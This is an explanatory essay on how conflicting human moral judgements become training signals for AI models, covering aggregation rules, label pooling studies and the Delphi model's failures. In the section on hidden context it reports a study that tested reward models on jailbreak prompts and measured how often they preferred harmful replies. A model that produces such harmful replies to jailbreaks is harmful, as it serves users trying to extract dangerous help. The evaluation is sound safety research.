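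Ordinary people might not agree. In the fourth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants gave many points to a car that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten people. The ambulance differs because it kills a bystander for the sake of its own patients, and some people may object to that. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that the intuition about the ambulance is widely shared, and the answer to this reply depends on whether it is.

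The argument's weakest point may be its assumption that staying at home avoids doing harm. A driver who stays at home also changes the traffic, and so changes who will exist. If this counts as bringing about the harms that follow, the extra weight given to doing harm applies to both options, and the remote effects give no reason to prefer staying at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that people normally regard the results of inactivity as things they allow. For instance, if Henry lies daydreaming while dust settles on a circuit and sets off an explosion that kills Bill, Henry seems to let Bill die, not to kill him. But they admit there are exceptions, such as when an earthquake throws one person on top of another and the first person stays there until the other suffocates. The first person has then done more than allow a death. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what explains the difference,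 or whether their argument recommends sitting still. They suspect that if it doesn't, it would require something almost as bad, such as a life without plans or intentions.

Their preferred solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. If some actions can be expected to do more good than harm in the long run, people have a strong reason to take them, and the argument no longer leads to paralysis. But this means giving up another common belief, that each person has only a moderate duty to help others.

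Nearly everyone rejects paralysis in practice. The closest precedent MacAskill and Mogensen mention is among devout Jains, who take extraordinary care not to harm living things and whose ideal death is to sit motionless until they starve. But people who go shopping may not have noticed any conflict with their moral views. Their judgement that harming is worse than allowing harm usually comes from thinking about cases with an identifiable victim, and they may never have meant it to cover the unknown effects of buying milk. So there is good evidence that people reject paralysis, but the claim that their judgement leads to it rests only on an argument.

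### Rules of thumb and principles

Sunstein offers a more general explanation of why sensible judgements can have bad results. He thinks much of everyday morality consists of heuristics, simple rules that work well in familiar cases and give bad answers in others. "Do not knowingly cause a death" is a good rule for someone playing a sport or working in the garden, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to build a motorway, knowing that some people will die on it.

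People may also apply the rule differently to the same risk. Suppose one company knows its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, while another knows that each of its ten million customers has a one in a million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. Sunstein predicts that people would punish the first company more severely, but he had no data on this example.

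Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff provide better evidence in a study of airbags. They asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a 0.01% chance of dying because of the airbag. More than two thirds of participants chose the first car, even though its drivers were almost twice as likely to die in such an accident. When the choice was simply between a 2% and a 1.01% risk, people preferred the lower one.

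Sunstein's explanation is that people have a rule against rewarding betrayal. The rule makes sense for a babysitter who neglects a child, but not for an airbag, which can't betray anyone. The experiment shows that people don't want the higher risk for its own sake, but not that those who chose the first car would change their minds if someone added up the risks for them.

Other cases are harder to classify as mistakes. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would lead the company to make a safer product. In the other, it would make the company more likely to withdraw the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty both times. Sunstein thinks they relied on their outrage and overlooked the consequences,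 and Baron reports that most did not seem to notice the issue of incentives. But someone who believes that punishment should depend only on what the company did would deliberately choose the same penalty in both versions.

In a reply to Sunstein, Ritov similarly argued that some of the judgements Sunstein describes come from moral rules that people deliberately maintain, even if those rules began as automatic reactions. A person who follows such a rule may know and accept that it sometimes leads to worse outcomes. Sunstein acknowledges that moral errors are much harder to prove than errors of fact or logic. He also allows that simple rules may do better overall than case-by-case calculation, because people who calculate can make mistakes or favour themselves.

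A developer can look for the difference by showing labellers the result their judgement leads to and asking whether they still hold it. As in the earlier checks, a random half of the labellers should answer again without seeing the result, for comparison. The developer should describe the result neutrally, because "you will miss your daughter's bedtime" and "you will be there for your friends" could push people in opposite directions. Labellers should also be able to limit a judgement without abandoning it.

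If the company shows Ana her lost week, she might say that it is fine to ignore calls while she is working or putting her daughter to bed. That would mean her original label was a rule of thumb, and the dataset should record the exceptions. But if she says that her friends come first, no matter what she has to give up, the assistant should keep putting the calls through.

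## Turning conflicting judgements into a training signal

Some conflicts will remain after a company has asked its labellers again, reworded the questions and compared the cases side by side. The company still has to turn the labels into numbers to train a model. The usual formulas resolve conflicting labels by arithmetic, without any warning, so minor choices in preparing the data can determine which judgement prevails.

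### Predicting a verdict

Suppose that 60 of 100 people call an act wrong and 40 call it acceptable. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of *q*, its average penalty in training, called the loss, is:

loss = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.98 at *q* = 0.9 and is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* = 0.6. The best prediction is therefore the share of people who said "wrong". Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that the same holds for any number of possible answers.

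The training formula preserves the disagreement, but turning the probabilities into a verdict usually removes it. If 60% of labellers judge an act wrong, a system that reports the more probable verdict will answer "wrong" every time. This is also the most accurate policy, since it matches a randomly chosen labeller 60% of the time. A system that answered "wrong" at random 60% of the time would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who picks the most accurate model will therefore tend to pick one that hides disagreement.

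Like the average effects in the Moral Machine, the 0.6 also doesn't show whether people firmly disagree or all waver in the same proportion.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, through the Bradley–Terry model. If *u* is an option's score, the predicted probability that people will choose A over B is:

P(A over B) = e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

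Equal scores predict an even split. A score 0.69 higher for A predicts that people will choose A two times in three, and a score 2 higher predicts that they will choose it 88% of the time.

This works well if people's choices fit a single scale from worst to best, but they may not. Suppose labellers say, by two to one in each case, that cancelling dinner (A) is worse than ignoring a call (B), that ignoring a call is worse than forgetting a birthday (C), and that forgetting a birthday is worse than cancelling dinner. To match the first two results, A must score 0.69 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C, which puts A 1.39 above C. But the last result requires C to score 0.69 more than A.

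No scores can satisfy all three, so training finds the closest fit, where each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its comparisons, equals its actual one. Here every option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third of those with the other, or half overall. Giving all three options the same score matches these overall win rates exactly, so the model predicts one half for every pair, as it would if the labellers had chosen at random. More labels in the same proportions would not change the result.

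This can happen even when every labeller is consistent. If Ana ranks the acts A, B, C from worst to least bad, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a third labeller ranks them C, A, B, then their majority votes on each pair produce the cycle above, known as a Condorcet cycle.

It is unclear how common such cycles are in real data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of labellers grows. This result must depend on further assumptions, such as a long list of options, because when people rank just three options at random, the chance of a cycle never rises above about 9%, however many people vote.

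A predicted even split can mean that people are evenly divided or that nobody has a preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats training as a kind of voting, explains that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but two are, under fairly mild assumptions.

### Mixing two kinds of question

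Ana rates ignoring the call as worse than cancelling dinner, but when she compares the two directly, she judges cancelling dinner to be worse. Suppose the company has many labellers like her, converts each pair of separate ratings into a comparison, and adds these to the direct comparisons. Ignoring the call is worse in all of the converted comparisons, while cancelling dinner is worse in 70% of the direct ones.

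If direct comparisons make up a share *c* of the data, cancelling dinner is marked as worse in a share 0.7*c* of all labels. This is more than half only if *c* is greater than 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%.

| Direct comparisons per 1,000 labels | Labels that call cancelling dinner worse | Learned score for dinner minus score for the call |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | −0.62 |
| 700 | 490 | −0.04 |
| 750 | 525 | 0.10 |
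| 1,000 | 700 | 0.85 |

The model's ranking therefore reverses between 700 and 750 direct comparisons, although no labeller has changed their mind. The company would have settled a moral issue through its budget for each kind of question, without anyone noticing. Giving the model each question's format as an extra input would keep the two rankings separate, but the company would still have to decide which one the assistant should use.

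Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested a real mixture of this kind in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons record which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. They then tested reward models on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Dropping the helpfulness data would not have been a solution, because the harmlessness model judged helpfulness with about 50% accuracy, which is roughly chance.

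### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the question's format or the labeller's identity or mood. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options.

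The proof uses the same property that gave the options in the cycle equal scores. The best fit matches each option's average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their average win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

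Suppose five labellers rank three ways for the assistant to handle a friend's call during working hours. Three of the labellers rank putting the call through first, taking a message second and declining the call last. The other two rank taking a message first, declining the call second and putting it through last.

| Response | Preferred to putting it through | Preferred to taking a message | Preferred to declining | Borda count |
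|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the call through | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Take a message | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Decline the call | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Putting the call through beats each alternative by majority vote, but taking a message gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that 58% of labellers would choose taking a message over putting the call through, but only 40% do. If the company had not offered declining as an option, putting the call through would have won by 60% to 40%. Including declining changed the winner, even though everyone ranks it below taking a message.

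This may be a reasonable outcome. Nobody ranks taking a message last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour such compromises over responses that a narrow majority likes and others strongly oppose. Critics usually object that it also favours bland responses. But the developer should choose the rule knowingly, and a developer who thinks the scores measure a shared opinion may not realise there was a choice.

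The rule also rewards dishonest ranking. If the three labellers who want calls put through had falsely ranked taking a message last, its Borda count would have fallen to 40%, and their favourite would have won with 60%.

Comparisons also don't record how much an outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, while a few need that information to afford college. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would do more good in total. The researchers proved that no method can always rank outcomes by average benefit using comparisons alone. But they warn that giving great weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

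### What researchers have found since

The later work that Halpern and colleagues survey shows that steps that look purely technical can change how the trained assistant behaves. Many developers, for example, take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training, to remove noise. Training then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the phone example, putting the call through wins two votes and taking a message wins one, so putting the call through comes first. Training on the same five opinions without the majority vote produces a different assistant.

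Near-duplicates can also distort the scores. Suppose the company's model declines the call in ten slightly different wordings, and the labellers treat them all alike. Taking a message always beats these ten responses, so its Borda count rises from 70% to about 95%, while putting the call through stays at 60%. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It requires a measure of how similar two responses are, which is hard to define for moral cases because changing "friend" to "stalker" alters one word but reverses the verdict.

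A real reward model also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model can therefore rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the lower-ranked one. Their proof doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The last step can magnify small errors. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to:

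(its original probability) × e^(β × score)

The number β controls how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. In the phone example, taking a message scores about 0.3 higher than putting the call through. If the two responses were equally likely before training and β is 10, the trained assistant will take a message about 95% of the time that it does one or the other, even though the five people disagreed about which it should do.

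*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes training formulas that correspond to other voting rules, each with its own advantages and failures. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the single score with a search for the mixture of responses that does best against any rival mixture. In a balanced cycle, it would choose each of the three options a third of the time. This represents the conflict more accurately than picking a winner, but it may be a strange way to behave. A friend could fairly complain if their calls got through on some days and not others for no reason.

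### Choosing how to pool the labels

Imagine that ten people judge whether it is wrong to ignore a particular call. Six call it wrong, three call it acceptable, and one would rather not decide. The company could train on quite different things:

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label, "wrong" |
| Dropping contested items | Nothing, if the company requires 80% agreement |
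| Keeping the spread of answers | 60% or 70% "wrong", depending on what the undecided person picks when made to choose |
| One model per person | Each person's answer, used only in that person's model |
| Recording indecision | 60% "wrong", 30% "acceptable", 10% undecided |

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared five ways of pooling conflicting ratings. Their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies to prompts about gender and disagreed on about 85% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the pooled toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' replies became.

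| Method | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The poor result for full agreement may partly reflect a lack of data, since raters agreed on only about 15% of the 1,761 replies. The comparison between averaging and majority vote is fairer because both leave at most one label per reply. Averaging did clearly better, which suggests majority voting discarded useful information. But the study tested whether models became less toxic, a goal where it is obvious which way models should change. It doesn't show which method best represents people's views on a moral question where they disagree about that.

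A majority vote can also discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged replies to 107 questions on sensitive local topics. Three participants saw each question and marked each of its three replies as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two replies had majority support, so keeping a single winner would have discarded at least one of them. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced a similar figure, about 80%. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden.

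Majority labels also omit people's reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the best language models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of ethical judgements but differed from people in the moral grounds they gave.

Dropping contested items, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ETHICS, makes the labels more consistent, but users will still ask the model about contested cases after release. Because its training data included no examples of people disagreeing, the model may answer these questions as confidently as it answers clear cases such as theft.

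Keeping the spread of judgements avoids this, and models can learn it fairly well. Jo fine-tuned a small language model on the distribution of Americans' answers to survey questions. On new questions, the average distance between the model's distribution and the real one fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. In a second experiment, a model trained in a similar way on answers from a game show unexpectedly lost its ability to write creatively.

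Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted the idea to reward models by learning a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, they ranked replies by the low end of the range, which penalises replies that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. The best version scored the harmful reply higher on 13% of jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. For moral judgements, though, this method would let a small group block any response it strongly dislikes.

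A spread of judgements also combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency, which Boerstler and colleagues found to be considerable on hard choices. Fitting one model per person separates the two, but it needs enough labels from each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that needs very few. Everyone shares a small set of scoring functions, and each person has their own weights for combining them, so a new labeller's comparisons only have to determine a handful of weights.

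If one assistant has to serve everybody, using separate models only postpones the choice of a voting rule. A simpler option is to keep one set of scores and estimate how reliable each labeller is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that the same person can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. The method may also treat someone who consistently holds a minority view as careless.

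### People who would rather not choose

Undecided labellers pose a separate problem, because it isn't obvious how to count "I can't decide". In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney in each of 15 cases. Sixty participants had to choose a patient, and 62 could also say that they would flip a coin.

| Participants | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Would flip a coin |
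|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. In the group that could flip a coin instead, the figure is 89% if developers ignore the flips and 77% if they count each flip as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces the 83%, so neither is a safe way to convert indecision into a vote. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. Many of them were leaning towards one patient but did not want to make the choice.

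McElfresh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The patients may seem equally deserving, both may seem very deserving or undeserving, or each may be better in some respects. Each reason leads to a different formula. In the simplest, which extends the Bradley–Terry model, flipping a coin has its own score λ, and *d* is the difference between the patients' scores:

P(flip) = e^λ / (e^*d* + e^−*d* + e^λ)

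If λ is 0, the formula predicts that people will flip a coin a third of the time when the patients are equal and 12% of the time when *d* is 2. It can't describe someone who refuses to choose because both patients have a strong claim, even though one claim is clearly stronger.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. When forced to choose, people picked the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the eight models with published figures. The models rarely took a coin flip when offered one, and most still didn't take the option when it instead read "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Newer models may behave differently.

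The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on decisions that McElfresh and colleagues had collected from 132 people. They used 30 decisions from each person for training, 3,960 in all, and each person's other ten for testing. For comparison, they trained two much simpler programs on the same training decisions alone.

| Model | Correct when people had to choose, before and after | Correct when people could flip a coin, before and after |
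|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54%, 69% | 41%, 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57%, 74% | 46%, 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58%, 77% | 45%, 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56%, 72% | 41%, 56% |
| Decision tree | –, 78% | –, 64% |
| Small neural network | –, 77% | –, 67% |

Training on a few thousand decisions can substantially change a model's moral choices. But the best language model, Qwen-3-14B, was only about as accurate as a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients. It was slightly less accurate than the tree when people had to choose and slightly more accurate when they could flip a coin. What the language models had learned about morality from text seems to have added little on this narrow task.

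Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but not when to flip them. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. In the earlier experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, people flipped 30% of the time. If the rate was similar here, random flips would have been wrong about 70% of the time, not much more often than the models' flips were.

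One likely reason is that the models received descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding. If some people flip coins often and others never do, the identity of the person deciding is hidden context that affects the answer. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues fitted a small neural network to just 20 decisions from each person. It predicted that person's other 20 decisions with 76% accuracy when coin flips were allowed, compared with 67% for the network trained on everyone's decisions. The test questions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Showing a large language model the same 20 decisions in its prompt, without fine-tuning, hardly helped.

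To keep all of these methods available, the company must save the original answers, including refusals, and record who gave each one and in what format. It can then fit the reward model twice, once on every comparison and once on majority votes, and list the pairs of responses whose order changes. The ranking of those pairs depends on the pooling method, so someone should review them before the assistant acts on that ranking.

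## What models trained directly on moral verdicts did

Delphi is the best-known model trained directly on everyday moral verdicts. Jiang and colleagues put a demonstration online in October 2021. People sent it more than four million queries and soon found some appalling answers.

### How Jiang and colleagues built Delphi

The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples come from four datasets, which asked people quite different things.

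| Source | Training examples | What people originally supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | A moral and an immoral action in the same short story |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Whether social media posts were offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Right-or-wrong labels on short, clear-cut scenarios |

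An early version also learned from comparisons between two actions, taken from *Scruples*.

Jiang and colleagues turned the four datasets into about 1.2 million descriptions paired with verdicts and 478,000 statements to accept or reject.

This conversion changed what some labels meant. The workers behind Social Bias Frames had marked posts as offensive, but the Norm Bank rewrites each post as the act of saying it and labels that act morally bad if the post was offensive. For every source except Social Chemistry, the researchers also supplied the phrase for each class, mostly from a handwritten list. So when Delphi outputs "it's bad" rather than "it's wrong", the choice of word may not reflect anyone's judgement.

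Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the people who supplied the labels. Based on the original papers, they describe the labelers as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

They started from UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model that had already been trained on commonsense questions. It has 11 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Common sense matters because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. A model can't judge whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has learned that this is dangerous.

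On unseen items from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with people 92.8% of the time. The researchers showed each of 1,000 verdicts to three crowdworkers and counted it as correct if most of them found it plausible. This standard is easier to meet than matching a label that someone gave without seeing the model's answer, because a person who would have said "it's rude" might still accept "it's okay". At the same error rate, almost 290,000 of the answers to the public's four million queries would have been wrong.

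Very little of the data was enough to produce most of this ability. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 93.2% with the full training set and 86.9% with 0.1% of it, or fewer than 2,000 examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no special moral training, scored 60.2% when asked directly and 82.8% with some examples in the prompt. A few examples in a prompt can't teach much morality, so GPT-3's lower score probably had a lot to do with the unfamiliar format.

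Delphi also handled added details well. Its output for "killing a bear" is "it's wrong", which becomes "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child, and "it's wrong" again if the purpose is to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. Adding a detail always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change matched only 74.5% of the time.

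### Atrocities with a benefit attached

Some of the worst answers came when a query combined a terrible act with a good purpose. Jiang and colleagues list "mass genocide for greater good" among the queries that Delphi got wrong. In one of their diagrams, Delphi classed it as neutral, meaning that it is up to the person, but classed "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative. According to a 2021 TechRadar headline, Delphi justified sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon if this created jobs.

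The researchers attribute this to the Norm Bank containing few trade-offs like committing genocide to help the economy, which makes sense because people don't ask advice columns about such choices. In everyday cases, a good purpose often excuses an act, as in the bear example. Delphi may have extended this pattern to acts that no purpose could excuse. The test with 259 situations would be a poor way to find this problem, because a verdict can move in the right direction but much too far.

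Even if all the labels about a bear or a missed appointment were sound, the model could still generalise from them to a verdict that every labeller would reject.

### Basic rights and other cultures

To test for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of them, or about 105. The errors were concentrated in a few categories, with a rate of 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. Delphi also denied some rights to rich people and beautiful people, though less often than to disadvantaged groups.

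When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 prompts. They suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. This is plausible, and it casts doubt on the higher error rate without "should", because a prompt saying that people from North Korea have the right to some freedom can be read as a claim about North Korean law. Rejecting that claim may be accurate and not prejudiced. The few errors that remained with "should", including some about homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to defend.

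Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It classed greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues count as correct. But it classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. Its training labels came mainly from Americans, so more labels from the same people probably wouldn't fix this.

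### Retraining on corrected answers

Jiang and colleagues trained an improved model, Delphi+, by adding 78,131 public queries to the training data. About 13,000 of the queries concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other social identities such as religion and nationality. Annotators saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong, which produced about 200,000 new examples.

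| Wording of the rights prompts | Delphi's error rate | Delphi+'s error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor people have the right to…" | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| "Poor people should have the right to…" | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The new data roughly halved the errors, so targeted correction can work. But the test, like most of the selected queries, was about social identities, so the table doesn't show whether Delphi+ also improved on subjects that the corrections hardly covered. Showing annotators the old answer may have led them to accept some verdicts they would not have given on their own. The researchers also tried adding explicit moral rules for verdicts like those on genocide.

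Verdicts on contested questions changed too. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that an early version of the demonstration answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal, so neither answer describes American opinion well. It isn't clear whether the developers intended this change. Anyone who updates a moral model should compare its verdicts on contested questions before and after, even if the update was meant to remove obvious errors.

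### Whether anyone should build such a model

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), the later version of their critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that models like Delphi are unsafe however accurate they become, partly because nobody can be held responsible for the verdicts. A worker who labels an act can defend that label, but neither controls nor even knows about the new verdicts a model derives from it. The developers can present those verdicts as the voice of the people.

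Talat and colleagues also think that moral progress depends on argument. Most people in some societies once accepted slavery, and this changed because others objected. A model that reproduces the judgements of one moment leaves no room for such objections, and they call this "populism without democracy". European law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but they have little chance of challenging a decision if they can't tell that a moral prediction influenced it.

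Another problem is that the model's verdict is based on a few words rather than the situation they describe. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" might mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment by Francis and others in which people responded differently to moral dilemmas in virtual reality than to the same dilemmas in writing.

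They propose building safety into products directly instead, as a seat belt protects passengers without understanding ethics. This is good advice for Ana's employer, which could let each owner list the people whose calls should always get through, and might then need no moral model. It is less helpful for a general chatbot, because someone may ask it whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, and almost any useful answer will involve a moral view.

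Jiang and colleagues reply that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, and that regulation and human supervision can't catch every harm. They answer the objection that morality is too personal and varied to teach by saying that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems. They accept that norms differ and change, and say developers will need to keep consulting people from many cultures. They also say Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how anyone should live.

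This is a good answer to the claim that there are no shared moral judgements for a model to learn. It doesn't answer the point about responsibility, because even if everyone agreed that cruelty is wrong, that wouldn't settle who is to blame when a model fails to detect it.

### The principles Delphi absorbed

Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi no general principles, but a model that can judge new cases must have learned some regularities. To find out which, Fraser and colleagues adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Delphi is sensitive to wording, so for many items they used ten differently worded prompts and combined the results.

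On one questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal rights and freedoms, less to purity and religious duty, and least to duties to the community. On another, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that treated everyone's welfare as equally important, and with none that justified harming some people for the greater good.

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels. The evidence for this is indirect. Some of the datasets record almost nothing about their workers, so the researchers relied partly on general studies of people who work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They also didn't test UNICORN, the model Delphi was built from, so some of these views may come from text used in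 earlier training.

Delphi's verdicts on particular cases often didn't fit this profile. Fraser and colleagues tested it on five stories designed to be disgusting but harmless, such as one about a family that cooks and eats its dog after a car killed it. In earlier research by Haidt and others, people whose morality centred on personal freedom and harm were unlikely to condemn such acts, but Delphi labelled all five wrong.

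Delphi also judged 11 of 16 merely odd acts to be wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had given such acts an average of only 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi's failure to match these ratings weakens Jiang and colleagues' defence of mixing moral and social norms in the Norm Bank.

Some of Delphi's answers contradicted each other. It rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society and the statement that such an action may be wrong, although one of them has to be true. On a ten-point score, its support was 3.5 for the idea that religious tradition makes an act right and 10 for the same idea about scripture.

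Other apparent conflicts are less convincing. In versions of the trolley cases Switch and Push, Delphi labelled diverting the streetcar acceptable, but not pushing a man in front of it. Fraser and colleagues see the first answer as inconsistent with Delphi's other answers that harm isn't justified by the greater good. But the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, supports both trolley answers. Similarly, Delphi's answers favoured loyalty to relatives who have done wrong but also allowed that opposing the family's beliefs may be right, and many sensible people would agree with both.

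People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect more of a model. They quote Jaques's remark that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A model can apply the same inconsistency to millions of people, far more than an inconsistent friend would affect.

### Using moral verdicts to steer other systems

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) tested whether moral predictions can change what another system does. It used text adventure games, in which players type an action and read what happens next. These games can award points for immoral acts, so an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) may learn to act immorally in pursuit of a high score. The researchers labelled the morality of actions in 25 games, then used a language model's moral knowledge to steer CALM, one of the best game-playing agents at the time.

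The steered agent behaved more morally by the researchers' labels and performed no worse in the games. This showed that moral predictions can influence actions as well as answers to questions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since current agents are far more capable and act outside games. Researchers could also label the game's actions in advance because its world is limited, but Ana's employer can't do that for every call an assistant might receive.

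When Delphi picked the sentences for a story generator, human readers rated the stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher on qualities such as kindness and fairness than stories from the strongest competing methods, with no loss of language quality.

### Side effects that researchers have measured

Training on moral verdicts can also affect behaviour that the verdicts don't cover. Jiang and colleagues found one benefit when they adapted Delphi to detect hate speech, using only a small number of new examples. Delphi beat the best competing model by about 4% on one collection of posts and 6% on another. The competitors included UNICORN, the same model without the moral training, so the Norm Bank probably caused the improvement. But the Norm Bank includes 28,000 posts that people had checked for offensive content, and these may have helped more than the verdicts about everyday situations.

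Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, tested whether fine-tuning weakened language models' agreement with social norms. They fine-tuned a range of models on four tasks, two based on Moral Stories, one on hate speech and one on everyday reasoning. The norms were those that American workers had written for Moral Stories, and the researchers worded each one in nine ways. Before and after training, they gave the models prompts such as "Stealing from others is" and compared the probability of approving words with that of disapproving ones.

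Fine-tuning consistently strengthened a model's existing moral leanings only when the new data shared them. Data expressing the opposite view sometimes weakened the leanings and sometimes strengthened them. Fine-tuning could also make verdicts less consistent. In one atypical case, after GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small, old model, had learned a new task, its verdict on an act contradicted its verdict on the same act reworded with "If I were" 76.7% of the time. Random answers would disagree only half the time, so the rewording must have tended to reverse the verdict.

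The study shows that success on a moral task doesn't guarantee that a model has adopted the values consistently. Its use of non-moral tasks also shows that a model's moral verdicts can change when nobody is trying to change them.

The most relevant experiments, from 2025 and 2026, come close to measuring the wider effects of training models on moral verdicts, but they use different training data or measure different outcomes. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B to predict ethical judgements, partly with data from Social Chemistry. Performance improved when the training also included the moral values behind each judgement, such as care or fairness. But these results cover only the prediction task, so they don't show what else changed in the models.

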